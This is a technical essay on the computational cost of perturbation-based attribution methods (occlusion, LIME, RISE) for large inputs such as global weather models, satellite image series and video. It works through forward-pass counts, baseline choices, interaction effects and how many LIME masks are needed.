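# Why occlusion, LIME and similar perturbation methods become impractical for very large space-time inputs

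## What perturbation methods measure and how large space-time inputs are

Perturbation methods are techniques for finding out which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on. An analyst hides part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest method, hides one patch at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the results. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also uses random combinations, but averages the outputs. Each change to the input requires another run of the model. A run takes little computation for a small photograph, but it can take a great deal for a weather model whose input covers the whole globe, or for a network that processes years of satellite images or a long video.

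A perturbation method produces an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the model as a function that turns an input into a single number, and an attribution as a way of dividing the credit for that number among the parts.

### One cell of a 4-by-4 image

For example, a model might take a greyscale image of 4 by 4 pixels, which has 16 input values, and score how likely it is to contain a bright diagonal line. The intact image scores 0.90. If painting the pixel in the second row and second column mid-grey lowers the score to 0.65, that pixel's attribution is the difference, 0.25. Computing attributions for all 16 pixels this way, altering one at a time, takes 17 runs of the model, one on the intact image and 16 on altered copies.

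A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and it is the unit of computation used from here on. The scalar target is the number being explained, here the score for a diagonal line. An image classifier outputs one such number for each class, but a weather model outputs whole maps, so the analyst has to choose a target. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for explaining weather models, offers two options: the forecast value at one point, or its mean over a latitude-longitude box. Its running example is the humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level around Zurich.

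Pixels can also be hidden in groups. Dividing the same image into four 2-by-2 blocks reduces the work to five forward passes, but all four pixels in a block then share one score. A region is a group that the analyst hides or keeps as a unit, and *d* is the number of regions. The same image therefore has *d* = 16 in the pixel version and *d* = 4 in the block version. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) give a full-scale example in *GNN-VIEW*. Their weather model takes in about 4.8 million numbers, which form 166 fields, each containing one variable at one time step over the whole globe. In one test they removed each field in turn, which takes 166 altered inputs, whereas removing each number in turn would take about 4.8 million.

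A mask *z* is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each region to keep and a zero for each region to hide. If *x* is the real input and *x′* contains the replacement values, the altered copy is *z* · *x* + (1 − *z*) · *x′*.

The replacement values are called the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters because a network has no input value that means "missing". In *REVEX*, a comparison of perturbation methods for video, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) found that filling regions with a solid colour such as black added so much noise that the networks failed to recognise the action whichever region was removed. They used a blurred copy of the video instead. Lucatelli and colleagues replaced removed weather values with their average in the training data. An attribution is always relative to the baseline. The 0.25 in the small example is the effect of the pixel's real brightness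 compared with mid-grey, and it might be different with a black baseline.

Hiding one region at a time can miss regions the model depends on. Suppose the model reports a diagonal whenever either of two pixels is bright. If both are bright, greying out either one leaves the score at 0.90, so both get an attribution of zero even though the model depends on the pair. This is why LIME and RISE hide about half the regions at once, in random combinations. The 16 pixels allow 2 to the power 16, or 65,536, different masks, so for larger inputs the analyst can only try a sample.

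### Why people use them

To use a perturbation method, an analyst only needs to feed the model altered inputs and read its outputs, without access to its weights, architecture or derivatives. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, observe that such methods can explain any machine-learning model. One of their examples is a study that applied LIME to seasonal rainfall forecasts for the western United States. The forecasts came from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, which has no useful derivative for a gradient method.

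The 2024 video comparison shows the same advantage among neural networks. Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran six perturbation methods on three networks of different design, and all six worked on every network. They also tried Grad-CAM and saliency tubes, which use the internal layers of a convolutional network. Neither could run on TimeSformer, a video transformer.

Many of the successful uses in meteorology, however, had few parts of the input to score. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 study of a thunderstorm classifier that ranked 20 variables by shuffling each one 500 times. That makes 10,000 shuffles, however fine the grid is. The difficulty starts when the analyst also wants to know which places and times matter.

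### The claim that they cannot be used

In *Explainable Earth Surface Forecasting under Extreme Events* (October 2024), Pellicer-Valero, Fernández-Torres and colleagues studied what drove a network's vegetation forecasts during a heatwave and drought in South America. The network used long series of satellite images, and they wrote that very compute-intensive methods such as occlusion and LIME "cannot be used in practice for such data".

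The remark is a single sentence at the end of a literature review paragraph. The paper gives no timing, count of forward passes or reference to support it, and goes on to use a gradient method. The objection was evidently to the amount of computation, not the quality of the explanations, since a few lines earlier the paper cites a comparison of ten methods on single satellite images in which occlusion and LIME were among the three best.

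Perturbation methods take a lot of computation. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, gives the many forward passes as the main drawback of LIME and RISE. Gaya-Morey and colleagues call working at the level of single pixels and frames "often infeasible", but they still produced explanations by dividing each video into about 200 regions for most of their methods. They add that time is rarely critical, since people mostly explain models while developing them.

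Later work also counts against reading "cannot be used" literally. In July 2026 Koprolin and colleagues ran RISE on Aurora, Microsoft's global weather model. Their masks used an 18-by-36 grid, with each cell spanning ten degrees of latitude and longitude, and they hid all altitudes in a column together. They did not use RISE on rollouts, the long forecasts in which a model's output becomes its next input, because it would have needed too many complete forecasts. Whether RISE and similar methods can be used therefore depends on how large the input is and how finely the analyst wants to divide it.

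### How large the inputs are

The usual reference input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Two of the networks in the video comparison take 80 frames at that resolution.

Each input to the satellite network is a minicube of 128 by 128 pixels at 495 dates, five days apart, with nine channels. Four channels are spectral bands, four are the seasonal averages of those bands, and one marks clouds.

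The weather model of Lucatelli and colleagues uses a coarse 1.5-degree grid. The standard for leading global models is 0.25 degrees, or 721 by 1,440 points. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) describes a current example from Google. The model takes six variables at each of 13 pressure levels and 12 more at a single level, for a total of 90 fields at each of two times six hours apart. It also takes the 12 single-level fields on a finer 0.1-degree grid, and 12 hourly satellite mosaics of 11 channels each.

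| Input | Positions | Values per position | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 224 × 224 = 50,176 | 3 | 150,528 |
| Video clip, 80 frames | 80 × 224 × 224 = 4,014,080 | 3 | 12.0 million |
| Weather input at 1.5 degrees | 121 × 240 = 29,040 | 166 | 4.8 million |
| Satellite minicube | 495 × 128 × 128 = 8,110,080 | 9 | 73.0 million |
| WeatherNext 3, one state at 0.25 degrees | 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 | 6 × 13 + 12 = 90 | 93.4 million |
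| WeatherNext 3, both states at 0.25 degrees | 1,038,240 | 2 × 90 = 180 | 186.9 million |
| WeatherNext 3, fields at 0.1 degrees | 1,801 × 3,600 = 6,483,600 | 2 × 12 + 12 × 11 = 156 | 1,011 million |

The last two rows total about 1.2 billion values, as many as in 8,000 photographs, not counting auxiliary inputs such as the time of day and the land-sea mask.

The minicube row is also incomplete, because the satellite network also receives 34 static maps of land cover and elevation and 24 series of weather data. These add only about 570,000 distinct values, but the software copies each map to every date and each weather series to every pixel before the data reach the network. This brings the total to 67 channels, or 543 million numbers. The network has to process all of them in every forward pass, although the copies add hardly anything for the analyst to explain.

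### What multiplies the cost

The total bill is a product of three quantities:

cost = *N* × *C* × *K*

*N* is the number of perturbed inputs for one explanation, *C* is the compute needed for one forward pass, and *K* is the number of explanations the analyst needs. For example, Gaya-Morey and colleagues explained 30 videos from each of three datasets on three networks, so *K* was 270 for each method. They used 1,000 perturbed inputs per explanation with LIME, so that method required 270,000 forward passes.

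The formula also allows a rough check of the October 2024 claim, because Pellicer-Valero and colleagues reported their training time. One sweep through 27,379 training minicubes took about 16 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor, or about two seconds per minicube. That time includes the backward pass, the extra computation that training needs, but the training series were shorter than the full 495 dates, so two seconds is a reasonable round figure for *C*. At that rate, hiding each of the 73 million values in turn would take more than four and a half years for a single minicube. A thousand random masks, the default in the public LIME software for images, would take about 33 minutes.

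The claim that perturbation methods become impractical for very large inputs is right about scores for single values but seems wrong about LIME with a modest number of masks, at least in terms of computing time. Whether a thousand masks can give a trustworthy answer depends on how many regions LIME has to distinguish.

*K* is the easiest of the three to overlook. In principle, every input value has an attribution for every output value. The minicube has 73 million inputs and one forecast image has 16,384 pixels, so a single date would need 1.2 trillion scores. Pellicer-Valero and colleagues avoided this by averaging the forecast over all pixels and the dates of interest to get one scalar target. They then compared 24 minicubes during the heatwave with the same places a year earlier, which required 48 explanations.

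Perturbation methods have a small advantage here because each forward pass returns the complete output, so the analyst can read several scalar targets from the same run. Both periods lie within the same image series, so one set of masks could in principle serve both, although different cases would still need separate runs. Sharing masks between the periods would make *K* 24, and the comparison would take about 13 hours at a thousand masks per minicube.

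*N* and *C* tend to rise together, since a larger input has more parts to hide and takes longer to process. Between Google's weather models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3, the input grew about sevenfold and the chip time per forecast about 25-fold. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presented the model behind WeatherNext 2, which takes 84 fields at two moments on the 0.25-degree grid, about 174 million values, and produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one TPU v5p, a Google chip for AI. WeatherNext 3 needs about 6.3 minutes on four such chips, or 25 chip-minutes. The larger input explains only part of this increase, because Rasp and colleagues also made the network wider and deeper and had it predict many more fields by the hour.

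Suppose an analyst wants to score every point on the finest input grid for one 15-day forecast, hiding everything at a point together. With the 2025 model, this takes 1,038,240 forecasts at about a minute each, or two years on one chip. With WeatherNext 3, it takes 6,483,600 forecasts at 25 chip-minutes each, or about 310 chip-years.

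## Occlusion: how many model runs a sliding mask takes

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the sliding-patch form of occlusion that later studies build on. They wanted to know whether an image classifier was detecting the object in a photograph or inferring it from the surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network and recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated the process across the photograph. They plotted each probability at the square's position, and low values on the resulting map show which parts the network relies on.

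In one of their photographs, which shows a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Each run returns probabilities for all the classes, so the same runs also gave a map of the most likely label. The label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, lettering produced the strongest response in the top convolutional layer, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so it is worth measuring the output as well as looking inside the network.

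### Counting the positions

Take one axis of the input, with length *N*. The patch has length *k* along this axis and moves by *s* each time, a distance known as the stride. It can start at 0, *s*, 2*s* and so on, as long as it still fits, so the last possible start is *N* − *k*. This gives floor((*N* − *k*)/*s*) + 1 positions, where floor means rounding down. The patch can take every combination of positions along the different axes, so the counts multiply:

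runs = product over all axes of [ floor((*N* − *k*)/*s*) + 1 ]

Occlusion runs the model once for each patch position and once on the intact input. A 16-by-16 patch that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 208/8 + 1 = 27 positions along each axis, or 27 × 27 = 729 in total. For a video of 80 such frames, a patch that also covers 8 frames and moves 4 at a time has 72/4 + 1 = 19 positions along the time axis, which brings the total to 729 × 19 = 13,851.

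A smaller stride takes more model runs. Fleuret notes in the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input* that occlusion takes one forward pass per mask location, ideally one per pixel. That would be 50,176 passes for the photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) found this "prohibitively slow" even for a single photograph in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They used a 29-by-29 patch with a stride of 3, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image.

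Captum, the library that Pellicer-Valero and colleagues used for their satellite study, moves the patch one step at a time unless the analyst chooses a larger stride. With a 16-by-16 patch on the photograph, this default takes 209 × 209 = 43,681 runs, about 60 times as many as a stride of 8. Captum also rounds up where the formula rounds down, and trims the last patch to fit the input. With 495 dates and non-overlapping patches of four dates, rounding down gives 123 positions and leaves the last three dates untested, while rounding up gives 124. When several patches cover the same value, Captum averages the differences from those patches.

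The number of runs depends on the length of each axis relative to the stride. If the patch and stride grow in proportion to the input, the number of runs stays about the same, although each run takes longer. If the analyst keeps them fixed to preserve the same detail in pixels and days, the number of runs grows with the number of positions in the input. Halving the patch and stride along all three axes of a video requires about eight times as many runs.

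### An estimate for the satellite minicube

The earlier estimate of about two seconds per run for the October 2024 satellite study comes from the 16-hour training sweep that Pellicer-Valero and colleagues reported, which works out to 2.1 seconds per minicube. That time includes the backward pass, which occlusion does not need.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the backward pass of a deep convolutional network usually takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. If the time divides the same way, one forward pass takes a third of 2.1 seconds, or 0.7 seconds.

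The timing applies to the training period, January 2018 to December 2021, which has 292 dates at five-day intervals. An input of that length has nine channels and 292 × 128 × 128 × 9 = 43,057,152 values. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels and four dates, applied to one channel at a time without overlap, has 8 × 8 × 73 × 9 = 42,048 positions.

| What the analyst hides in each run | Runs | Estimated time per explanation |
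|---|---|---|
| One value | 43,057,152 | 350 days |
| 16 × 16 pixels, 4 dates, one channel, overlapping by half | 293,625 | 57 hours |
| 16 × 16 pixels, 4 dates, one channel, no overlap | 42,048 | 8.2 hours |
| 16 × 16 pixels, 4 dates, all nine channels, no overlap | 4,672 | 55 minutes |

The study needs 48 explanations, two for each of 24 minicubes. With the 42,048 patches, these would take about 16 days on one A100. The runs are independent, so 16 A100s could finish in about a day.

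Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high. The 16 hours probably include loading each minicube and updating the weights, whereas occlusion can keep the same minicube in memory and doesn't update any weights. The team trained on one minicube at a time because no more would fit in memory. Occlusion needs no backward pass, so the processor doesn't have to store intermediate results and could probably handle several altered copies at once.

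More time can be saved because this network processes the dates in order, so inputs after the target dates cannot affect the output and their attribution is exactly zero. For a target in October 2020, leaving out the last 30% of the patches and stopping each run at the target would together halve the time. If the analyst also used one set of runs for both years, all 24 minicubes would take about four days.

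Other assumptions make the estimate too low. With all 495 dates, there are 71,424 patches and each run takes 1.7 times as long, so one explanation would take about 24 hours. The count also leaves out the 34 static maps and the 24 weather series. Dividing these the same way would add 2,176 and 1,752 runs, about 9% more in total. The assumed ratio of backward to forward pass could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, which would change the 8.2 hours to about 12 or 6 hours, respectively.

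Each of these corrections is far smaller than the difference in model runs between hiding patches and hiding single values. Hiding 43 million values in turn is infeasible for 48 explanations, but hiding patches an eighth of the image wide and 20 days long is only slow. Pellicer-Valero and colleagues still had a good reason to prefer a gradient method, since theirs took only nine steps per explanation and scored every value.

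### Parts that matter only together

Hiding one patch at a time can give the wrong answer however many positions the analyst tests. In the earlier example with two bright pixels, greying out either one left the score at 0.90. Suppose that greying out both lowers it to 0.20. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) contains a formula for the part of the change that belongs to the pair:

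interaction = *f*(both changed) − *f*(only the first changed) − *f*(only the second changed) + *f*(neither changed)

Here this is 0.20 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.90 = −0.70. Both single attributions are zero, so the interaction accounts for the whole drop.

The opposite error occurs when the model needs both pixels. Greying out either one then lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, so each gets an attribution of 0.70, although greying out both also lowers the score by only 0.70. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) proposes a check based on the same comparison, in which a large gap between the effect of a pair and the sum of the two separate effects indicates an interaction.

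Running the check on every pair of *d* patches takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 more runs. For the minicube's 42,048 patches, this is about 884 million runs, or 20 years for one explanation at 0.7 seconds per run. Even the photograph with 729 patches has 265,356 pairs. Checking every pair would still leave groups of three or more untested.

Satellite series probably contain many such pairs, since two clear images taken a few days apart show almost the same fields. The network also had to learn to forecast from incomplete input, because more than half of the training minicubes were at least 50% covered by cloud, and its forecasts seemed robust to this. If hiding one patch has little effect on the forecast, this may be because other dates contain the same information.

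Larger patches help when the duplicates are neighbours, because one patch can then hide both. Another option is to start with everything hidden and restore the parts one at a time in a random order, so that each part is tested while many others are hidden. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), a study of how models find the start and end of actions in long videos, reports that this takes *N* + 1 forward passes per order, where *N* is the number of parts and can reach thousands. On the minicube, ten orders would take about three and a half days. That is far less than 20 years, but the method spreads joint effects over the parts and does not identify the pairs.

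### Choosing what to put in the gap

The count so far assumes that each mask position takes one run and that the replacement values take no time to generate. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the baseline, which also affects what the result means. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of regression models in geoscience, calls attribution without a defined baseline an ill-defined task.

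Captum replaces hidden values with zero by default, but what zero means depends on how the analyst scaled the data. Agarwal and Nguyen's zero image is mid-grey, because their preprocessing subtracts the average colour. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that in weather data expressed as standardised anomalies (departures from normal), zero stands for climatology, the long-term average for the time of year. In the minicube, the satellite bands are unscaled, so zero means a surface that reflects no light. With the team's scaling of the weather variables, zero is almost the lowest value in the training data, so hiding a temperature series with zeros would replace it with extreme cold.

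Climatology seems a better choice for a drought study, and the minicube already contains it for the four satellite bands. An attribution then measures how much the departure from a normal season contributed. One could also mark the hidden patch as cloudy in the cloud channel, which is close to marking it as missing. But Pellicer-Valero and colleagues found strong attributions for cloud-covered pixels, perhaps because cloud helps predict vegetation. If so, adding false cloud would also change the forecast.

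Filling a patch with its own average colour hides little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that this changes the model's predictions less than filling all the patches with any single colour, and that the effect weakens as the patches get smaller and more uniform. A finer map needs smaller patches and therefore more model runs, but with this fill each run yields less information.

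Blurring has a similar weakness. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in several ways and tested whether a classifier could still identify the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% with the bird blurred and 13.3% with the bird greyed out. Replacing the bird using an inpainter, a generative model that fills a gap with plausible content, lowered accuracy to 8.9%. Random noise lowered it further, to 4.4%, so removing the information and keeping the picture realistic are separate aims.

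Unrealistic fillings distort the attribution because the model reacts to the filling itself. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003 when they greyed out the background and left the car visible. They also slid a 53-by-53 patch over 1,000 photographs. At positions outside the box around the object, a grey patch changed the probability by 0.09 on average and an inpainted patch by 0.04. The grey patches therefore produced spurious blobs of high attribution around the object.

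In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) measured how far different ways of filling gaps in an image move it from the model's training data. Their classifier predicted hair colour from celebrity photographs, and their score for this distance rises as an image becomes less like the training photographs. They developed the fillings for LIME, but occlusion also has to fill gaps.

| Input to the classifier | Score |
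|---|---|
| Real photographs | 413 |
| Generated changes, three methods | 398 to 418 |
| Segments filled with their own average | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Photographs from an unrelated dataset | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |

Black segments scored worse than photographs from a different dataset. They also pushed the classifier towards "black hair", which shows that a filling can add evidence of its own. Explanations based on generated changes overlapped better with the areas of hair that people had marked. This is only moderate evidence that they describe the model better, since a model may rely on something other than the hair. Ademi and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring pixels first and measure how fast the output changes. Each filling did best when the test used it to replace the removed pixels, so these tests cannot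 show which baseline is right.

Generating a filling adds time to every run. If one filling takes time *G*, the total for one explanation is *N* × (*C* + *G*) instead of *N* × *C*. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image, or about 15 minutes for 4,356 positions. Ademi and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to make 1,000 altered images with simple fillings, 5 seconds with the faster of their generative models and 35 seconds with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. Their images were only 64 by 64 pixels. For the minicube, the analyst would first have to train a generative model on satellite series. If making each filling then took as long as running the forecasting network, the explanation would take 16 hours instead of eight.

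Filling each masked patch with random draws multiplies the number of model runs. In Prediction Difference Analysis, the analyst draws replacement pixels that fit the pixels around the gap. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as an approximation to sampling what could plausibly have been there. Each draw is only one possibility, so the analyst has to average over several. Ten draws per patch would increase the run time from about eight hours to 82.

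Schlegel and Hänsch, in *On Perturbation-Based XAI for Flood Detection from SAR Images* (2024), tested how much such choices matter in practice. Their network marked water in satellite radar images. They hid patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels across, and filled them in five ways:

- the average of each channel
- random values resembling water
- random values resembling the surroundings
- the patch's own pixels in random order
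- patches from other images

The maps partly contradicted each other. When the covered area was filled with the average or with values from other images, both of which mostly resemble dry land, covering water made the water prediction worse and covering land had almost no effect. When it was filled with water-like values, covering land made the prediction worse and covering water had almost no effect.

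Patch size also mattered. The largest patches mostly covered both water and land, which made their scores hard to interpret. Scores from the smallest patches followed the outlines in the image, but these patches changed the average water probability by only a few ten-thousandths, compared with around a hundredth for the largest. Without overlap, a tile of 256 by 256 pixels takes 4 runs with the largest patches and 1,024 with the smallest. Schlegel and Hänsch averaged ten versions of every filling except the plain average, which raises the 1,024 runs to 10,240 for those fillings.

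They considered this dependence on settings a more serious problem than the computing time, and noted that occlusion cannot show whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the filling added some. But checking whether a map depends on the filling also adds computing time, because the analyst has to make the map several times. Trying five fillings on the minicube would take about 41 hours, even with one draw per filling.

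### When the object moves

A fixed block works for a field in a satellite series because the field stays at the same pixels from one date to the next. In a video, a person may walk out from behind the block after a few frames. The person is then visible in the rest of the clip, so the score hardly changes. A block large enough to cover the person's whole path would also hide much of the background.

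Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification* (2023), made the mask follow the motion. They placed points 8 pixels apart on the first frame of a clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 points. They then shifted each point by the optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A 16-by-16-pixel square around each point moves with it, tracing a bent tube through the clip. The tube ends if the point leaves the picture.

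They also merged tubes that moved alike, because a person usually covers more than one square. To compare two tubes, they listed each point's movements from frame to frame and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is highest when the movements have the same direction throughout. They then combined each tube with the ones most similar to it and hid the whole group in a single run. Parts that move together often belong to the same object, so hiding them together catches some of the interactions that hiding single patches misses, without testing all pairs.

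The method also takes fewer runs. For comparison, Uchiyama and colleagues slid an ordinary block of 8 frames by 16 by 16 pixels through the clip, with strides of 2 frames and 8 pixels. The formula gives 5 × 13 × 13 = 845 positions, and an explanation took 4.76 seconds on average, compared with 0.73 seconds for the 196 tubes. Most of the saving comes from the time axis, where a tube spans the whole clip and so has only one position. But each tube has one score for all its frames, so the scores give little information about when the important moment occurred.

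Merged tubes mostly gave better results than the fixed block. On two networks, the highest-scoring point fell on or near the person more often with the tubes, in 73% of cases versus 66% on one network and 79% versus 72% on the other. The tubes also did better on both networks when Uchiyama and colleagues restored the highest-scoring pixels first. In the deletion test, the tubes did better on one network and slightly worse on the other.

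*Disentangling Where and When* (November 2026) describes a method with one mask for the important areas and another for the important frames. It replaces each hidden frame with the nearest visible one, which keeps every frame realistic and adds little computing time. Instead of sliding the masks, the method adjusts both over 500 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass, and takes about 12 seconds for a clip of eight frames. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, so it does not grow with the number of possible patch positions, but the analyst needs access to the model's gradients.

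## LIME: how many random samples a local linear model needs

Occlusion measures each region separately, whereas LIME estimates the effects of all the regions together from one set of random masks. The method comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near the input being explained. The simple model, called a surrogate, is usually linear. It assigns each region a number, called its attribution, and predicts the output by adding up the attributions of the visible regions.

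### The algorithm

For an image, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the image into *d* regions. These are usually superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. For video, supervoxels do the same job over several frames.
2. Draw *n* random masks. In the common image software, each region has a 50% chance of staying visible.
3. Run the model on each altered image and record the scalar target *y*.
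4. Give each altered image a weight *π*, which is higher the closer its mask is to the intact image.
5. Fit the linear surrogate to the outputs.

The fit in the last step chooses a constant *b*₀ and one coefficient *b* per region to make this total as small as possible:

sum over masks of *π* · (*y* − *b*₀ − sum over regions of *b* · *z*)² + *λ* · (sum over regions of *b*²)

Here *z* is 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. The first part measures how badly the surrogate predicts the model's outputs. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large coefficients, and *λ* sets its strength. Ribeiro and colleagues used a different penalty, which limited the surrogate to a fixed number of regions (ten in their image example). They chose the regions with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the surrogate on those regions without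 a penalty.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) lists the usual settings of LIME's image software: 1,000 masks, about 100 superpixels and *λ* = 1. The software fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. Agarwal and Nguyen also used 1,000 masks, but with 50 superpixels.

In the earlier example with two bright pixels, occlusion gave both an attribution of zero, but LIME's random masks sometimes hide both pixels at once. The average score is 0.90 when the first pixel is visible. When it is hidden, the score is 0.90 or 0.20, depending on the second pixel, and the average is 0.55. LIME therefore gives the first pixel 0.35, and the second gets the same. In the opposite case, where the model needs both pixels, LIME again gives each 0.35, whereas occlusion gave each 0.70. LIME's attributions add up to the full drop of 0.70 in both cases, but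 they don't show which case applies.

In both cases, each of the surrogate's four possible predictions is also off by 0.175, because no sum of two fixed numbers can reproduce the interaction. These errors act like noise when LIME estimates a coefficient from a random sample, so they affect how many masks it needs.

Fitting the linear model takes roughly *n* × *d*² multiplications, or 10 million for 1,000 masks and 100 regions, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Almost all the time goes into running the model being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under 3 seconds, using 5,000 samples. Explaining Inception, Google's image network, took around 10 minutes. If that also took 5,000 samples, each run lasted about 0.12 seconds. Ribeiro's roadmap for the software lists faster image explanations as a goal, because a few minutes "is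 too slow".

### At least as many masks as regions

A surrogate for *d* regions has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, including the constant. With fewer than *d* + 1 masks, infinitely many surrogates fit the outputs perfectly, with different attributions. The software still produces a map, because the penalty favours the surrogate with the smallest coefficients, so the analyst may not notice the problem.

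With the 42,048 patches that occlusion used on the satellite minicube, LIME would need at least 42,049 runs. At 0.7 seconds per run, this would take 8.2 hours, the same as occlusion. A thousand masks would take 12 minutes but could not determine the attributions of so many patches. However, if only a few patches matter, sparse regression methods such as Lasso can estimate the attributions with fewer masks than patches.

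### Smaller regions have smaller effects

Using more masks than regions makes the answer unique, but that answer can still be mostly noise. The number of masks needed depends on the size of the effects.

Take one region and give all the masks equal weight. About *n*/2 masks leave the region visible and *n*/2 hide it. Its coefficient is essentially the average output of the first group minus that of the second, after allowing for the other regions. Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of the outputs that the linear fit leaves unexplained. Each average then has a variance of *s*² / (*n*/2), and the variance of the difference is twice that, 4*s*²/*n*. The standard error is the square root:

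standard error = 2*s* / √*n*

Now suppose that hiding the whole input changes the output by *D*, and that all *d* regions contribute equally. Each region's effect is then *D*/*d*. To detect it at *k* standard errors, the analyst needs *D*/*d* to be at least 2*ks*/√*n*, which gives:

*n* = 4*k*²*s*²*d*² / *D*²

The number of masks LIME needs grows with the square of the number of regions. Splitting every region in two cuts each region's effect in half. Estimating these smaller effects with the same relative precision requires half the standard error, which takes four times as many masks.

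With *k* = 3 and *s* = 0.1*D*, the formula becomes *n* = 0.36*d*². An explanation with 200 regions then needs 14,400 masks, which take 2.8 hours on the minicube. With 10,000 regions, it needs 36 million masks, which take 292 days. Fitting the linear model would still take little of that time, about six minutes on a processor that does ten trillion multiplications a second.

Under these assumptions, the same formula gives about 53 regions as the limit for the usual 1,000 masks and about 118 for 5,000. Splitting the minicube's image into quarters and its time span into twelve four-month periods, with all channels hidden together, would give 48 regions. Regions this large could show which season mattered for a drought forecast, but they are unlikely to show which field did.

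Effects are rarely equal, and a region with a large effect is easier to find. The 2024 video comparison by Gaya-Morey and colleagues used LIME with 1,000 masks and about 200 regions per video. If *s* was 0.1*D* there too, the standard error was 0.0063*D*, more than the average region's share of 0.005*D*. A region would have to contribute about four times the average share to stand out at three standard errors. That may be enough to find the person in a video, but the other regions' scores would be unreliable.

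With many regions, three standard errors is also a lenient threshold. About 0.27% of the estimates fall beyond it by chance, or 27 regions out of 10,000. Raising the threshold to four standard errors requires 1.8 times as many masks.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not have thousands of regions in mind for LIME. They thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. That objection is weaker for a weather map than for a list of words, because people can take in thousands of values on a map at a glance.

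### When the growth is milder

The quadratic growth depends on *s* staying the same as the regions get smaller. If the model is additive, meaning each region contributes a fixed amount whatever else is visible, the surrogate fits perfectly and *s* is zero. About *d* + 1 masks then recover every attribution exactly, as long as no mask is redundant. Occlusion would give the same answer with the same number of runs, so LIME has no advantage in that case.

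Many models probably lie in between. When the regions are small, every mask hides about half of each large area of the input, so the output of a model that responds smoothly varies less from mask to mask. With *d* equal effects, the surrogate explains a variance of *D*²/(4*d*), which shrinks as *d* grows. If the surrogate always explains half of the total variance, the unexplained variance shrinks at the same rate. The formula then reduces to *n* = *k*²*d*, so the number of masks grows only in proportion to the number of regions.

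| Regions | Masks if *s* stays at 0.1*D* | Masks if the fit explains half the variance | Masks for a purely additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 900 | 450 | 51 |
| 200 | 14,400 | 1,800 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 9,000 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 36 million | 90,000 | 10,001 |
| 42,048 | 636 million | 378,432 | 42,049 |

The last row is the minicube divided into the patches from the occlusion estimate. One explanation takes 14 years in the first case, three days in the second and 8.2 hours in the third. An analyst can find out which case applies by running a few thousand masks and checking how much of the variance the surrogate explains on masks left out of the fit. I expect a real network to fall between the extremes, partly because some of the unexplained variance comes from how the network responds to the fillings.

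### When the model needs several regions together

The number of samples needed can also grow much faster than quadratically. Garreau and Mardaoui derived LIME's coefficients for a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over *p* superpixels, the detector outputs 1 only when all *p* are visible, which happens in one out of 2^*p* masks. LIME gives each of these superpixels a coefficient of about 1/2^(*p*−1). Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 masks and repeating the experiment five times.

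Putting this coefficient into the standard error formula gives roughly *k*² × 2^*p* masks. With *k* = 3, a shape covering 10 superpixels takes about 9,000 masks, and one covering 20 takes 9.4 million. Halving the regions along all three axes of a video could turn 5 regions into 40, which would take about 10 trillion masks by this formula.

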